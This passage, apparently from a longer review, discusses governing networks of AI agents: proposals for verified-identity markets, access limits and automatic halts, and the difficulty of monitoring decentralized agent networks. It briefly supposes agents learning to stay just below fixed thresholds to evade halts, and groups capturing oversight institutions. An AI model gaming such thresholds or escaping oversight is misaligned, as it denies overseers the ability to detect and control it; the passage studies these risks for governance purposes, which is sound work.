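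Tomašev and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this kind of remedy. They suggest a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of aligning one opaque mind. They propose markets with verified identities, limits on what each agent may access, and automatic halts when activity rises suddenly. They recognise that agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, and that a powerful group might capture the institutions meant to oversee it. They report no experiments. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), the patchwork hypothesis exposes a gap in the paper's own scheme for governing agents, which had assumed that general intelligence would appear in one identifiable agent. The paper calls for monitoring that would detect general intelligence in either a single agent or a network.

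Such monitoring needs someone who can see most of the interactions. The purchasing company can log the hand-offs within its own assistant, but not what A's component does for other customers. Any one party would see even less in the systems that *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes, where agents on people's own devices find one another and cooperate directly. The design aims to protect privacy and avoid dependence on a central platform, but without one, nobody may be able to notice that a group of agents has begun to act as one agent.
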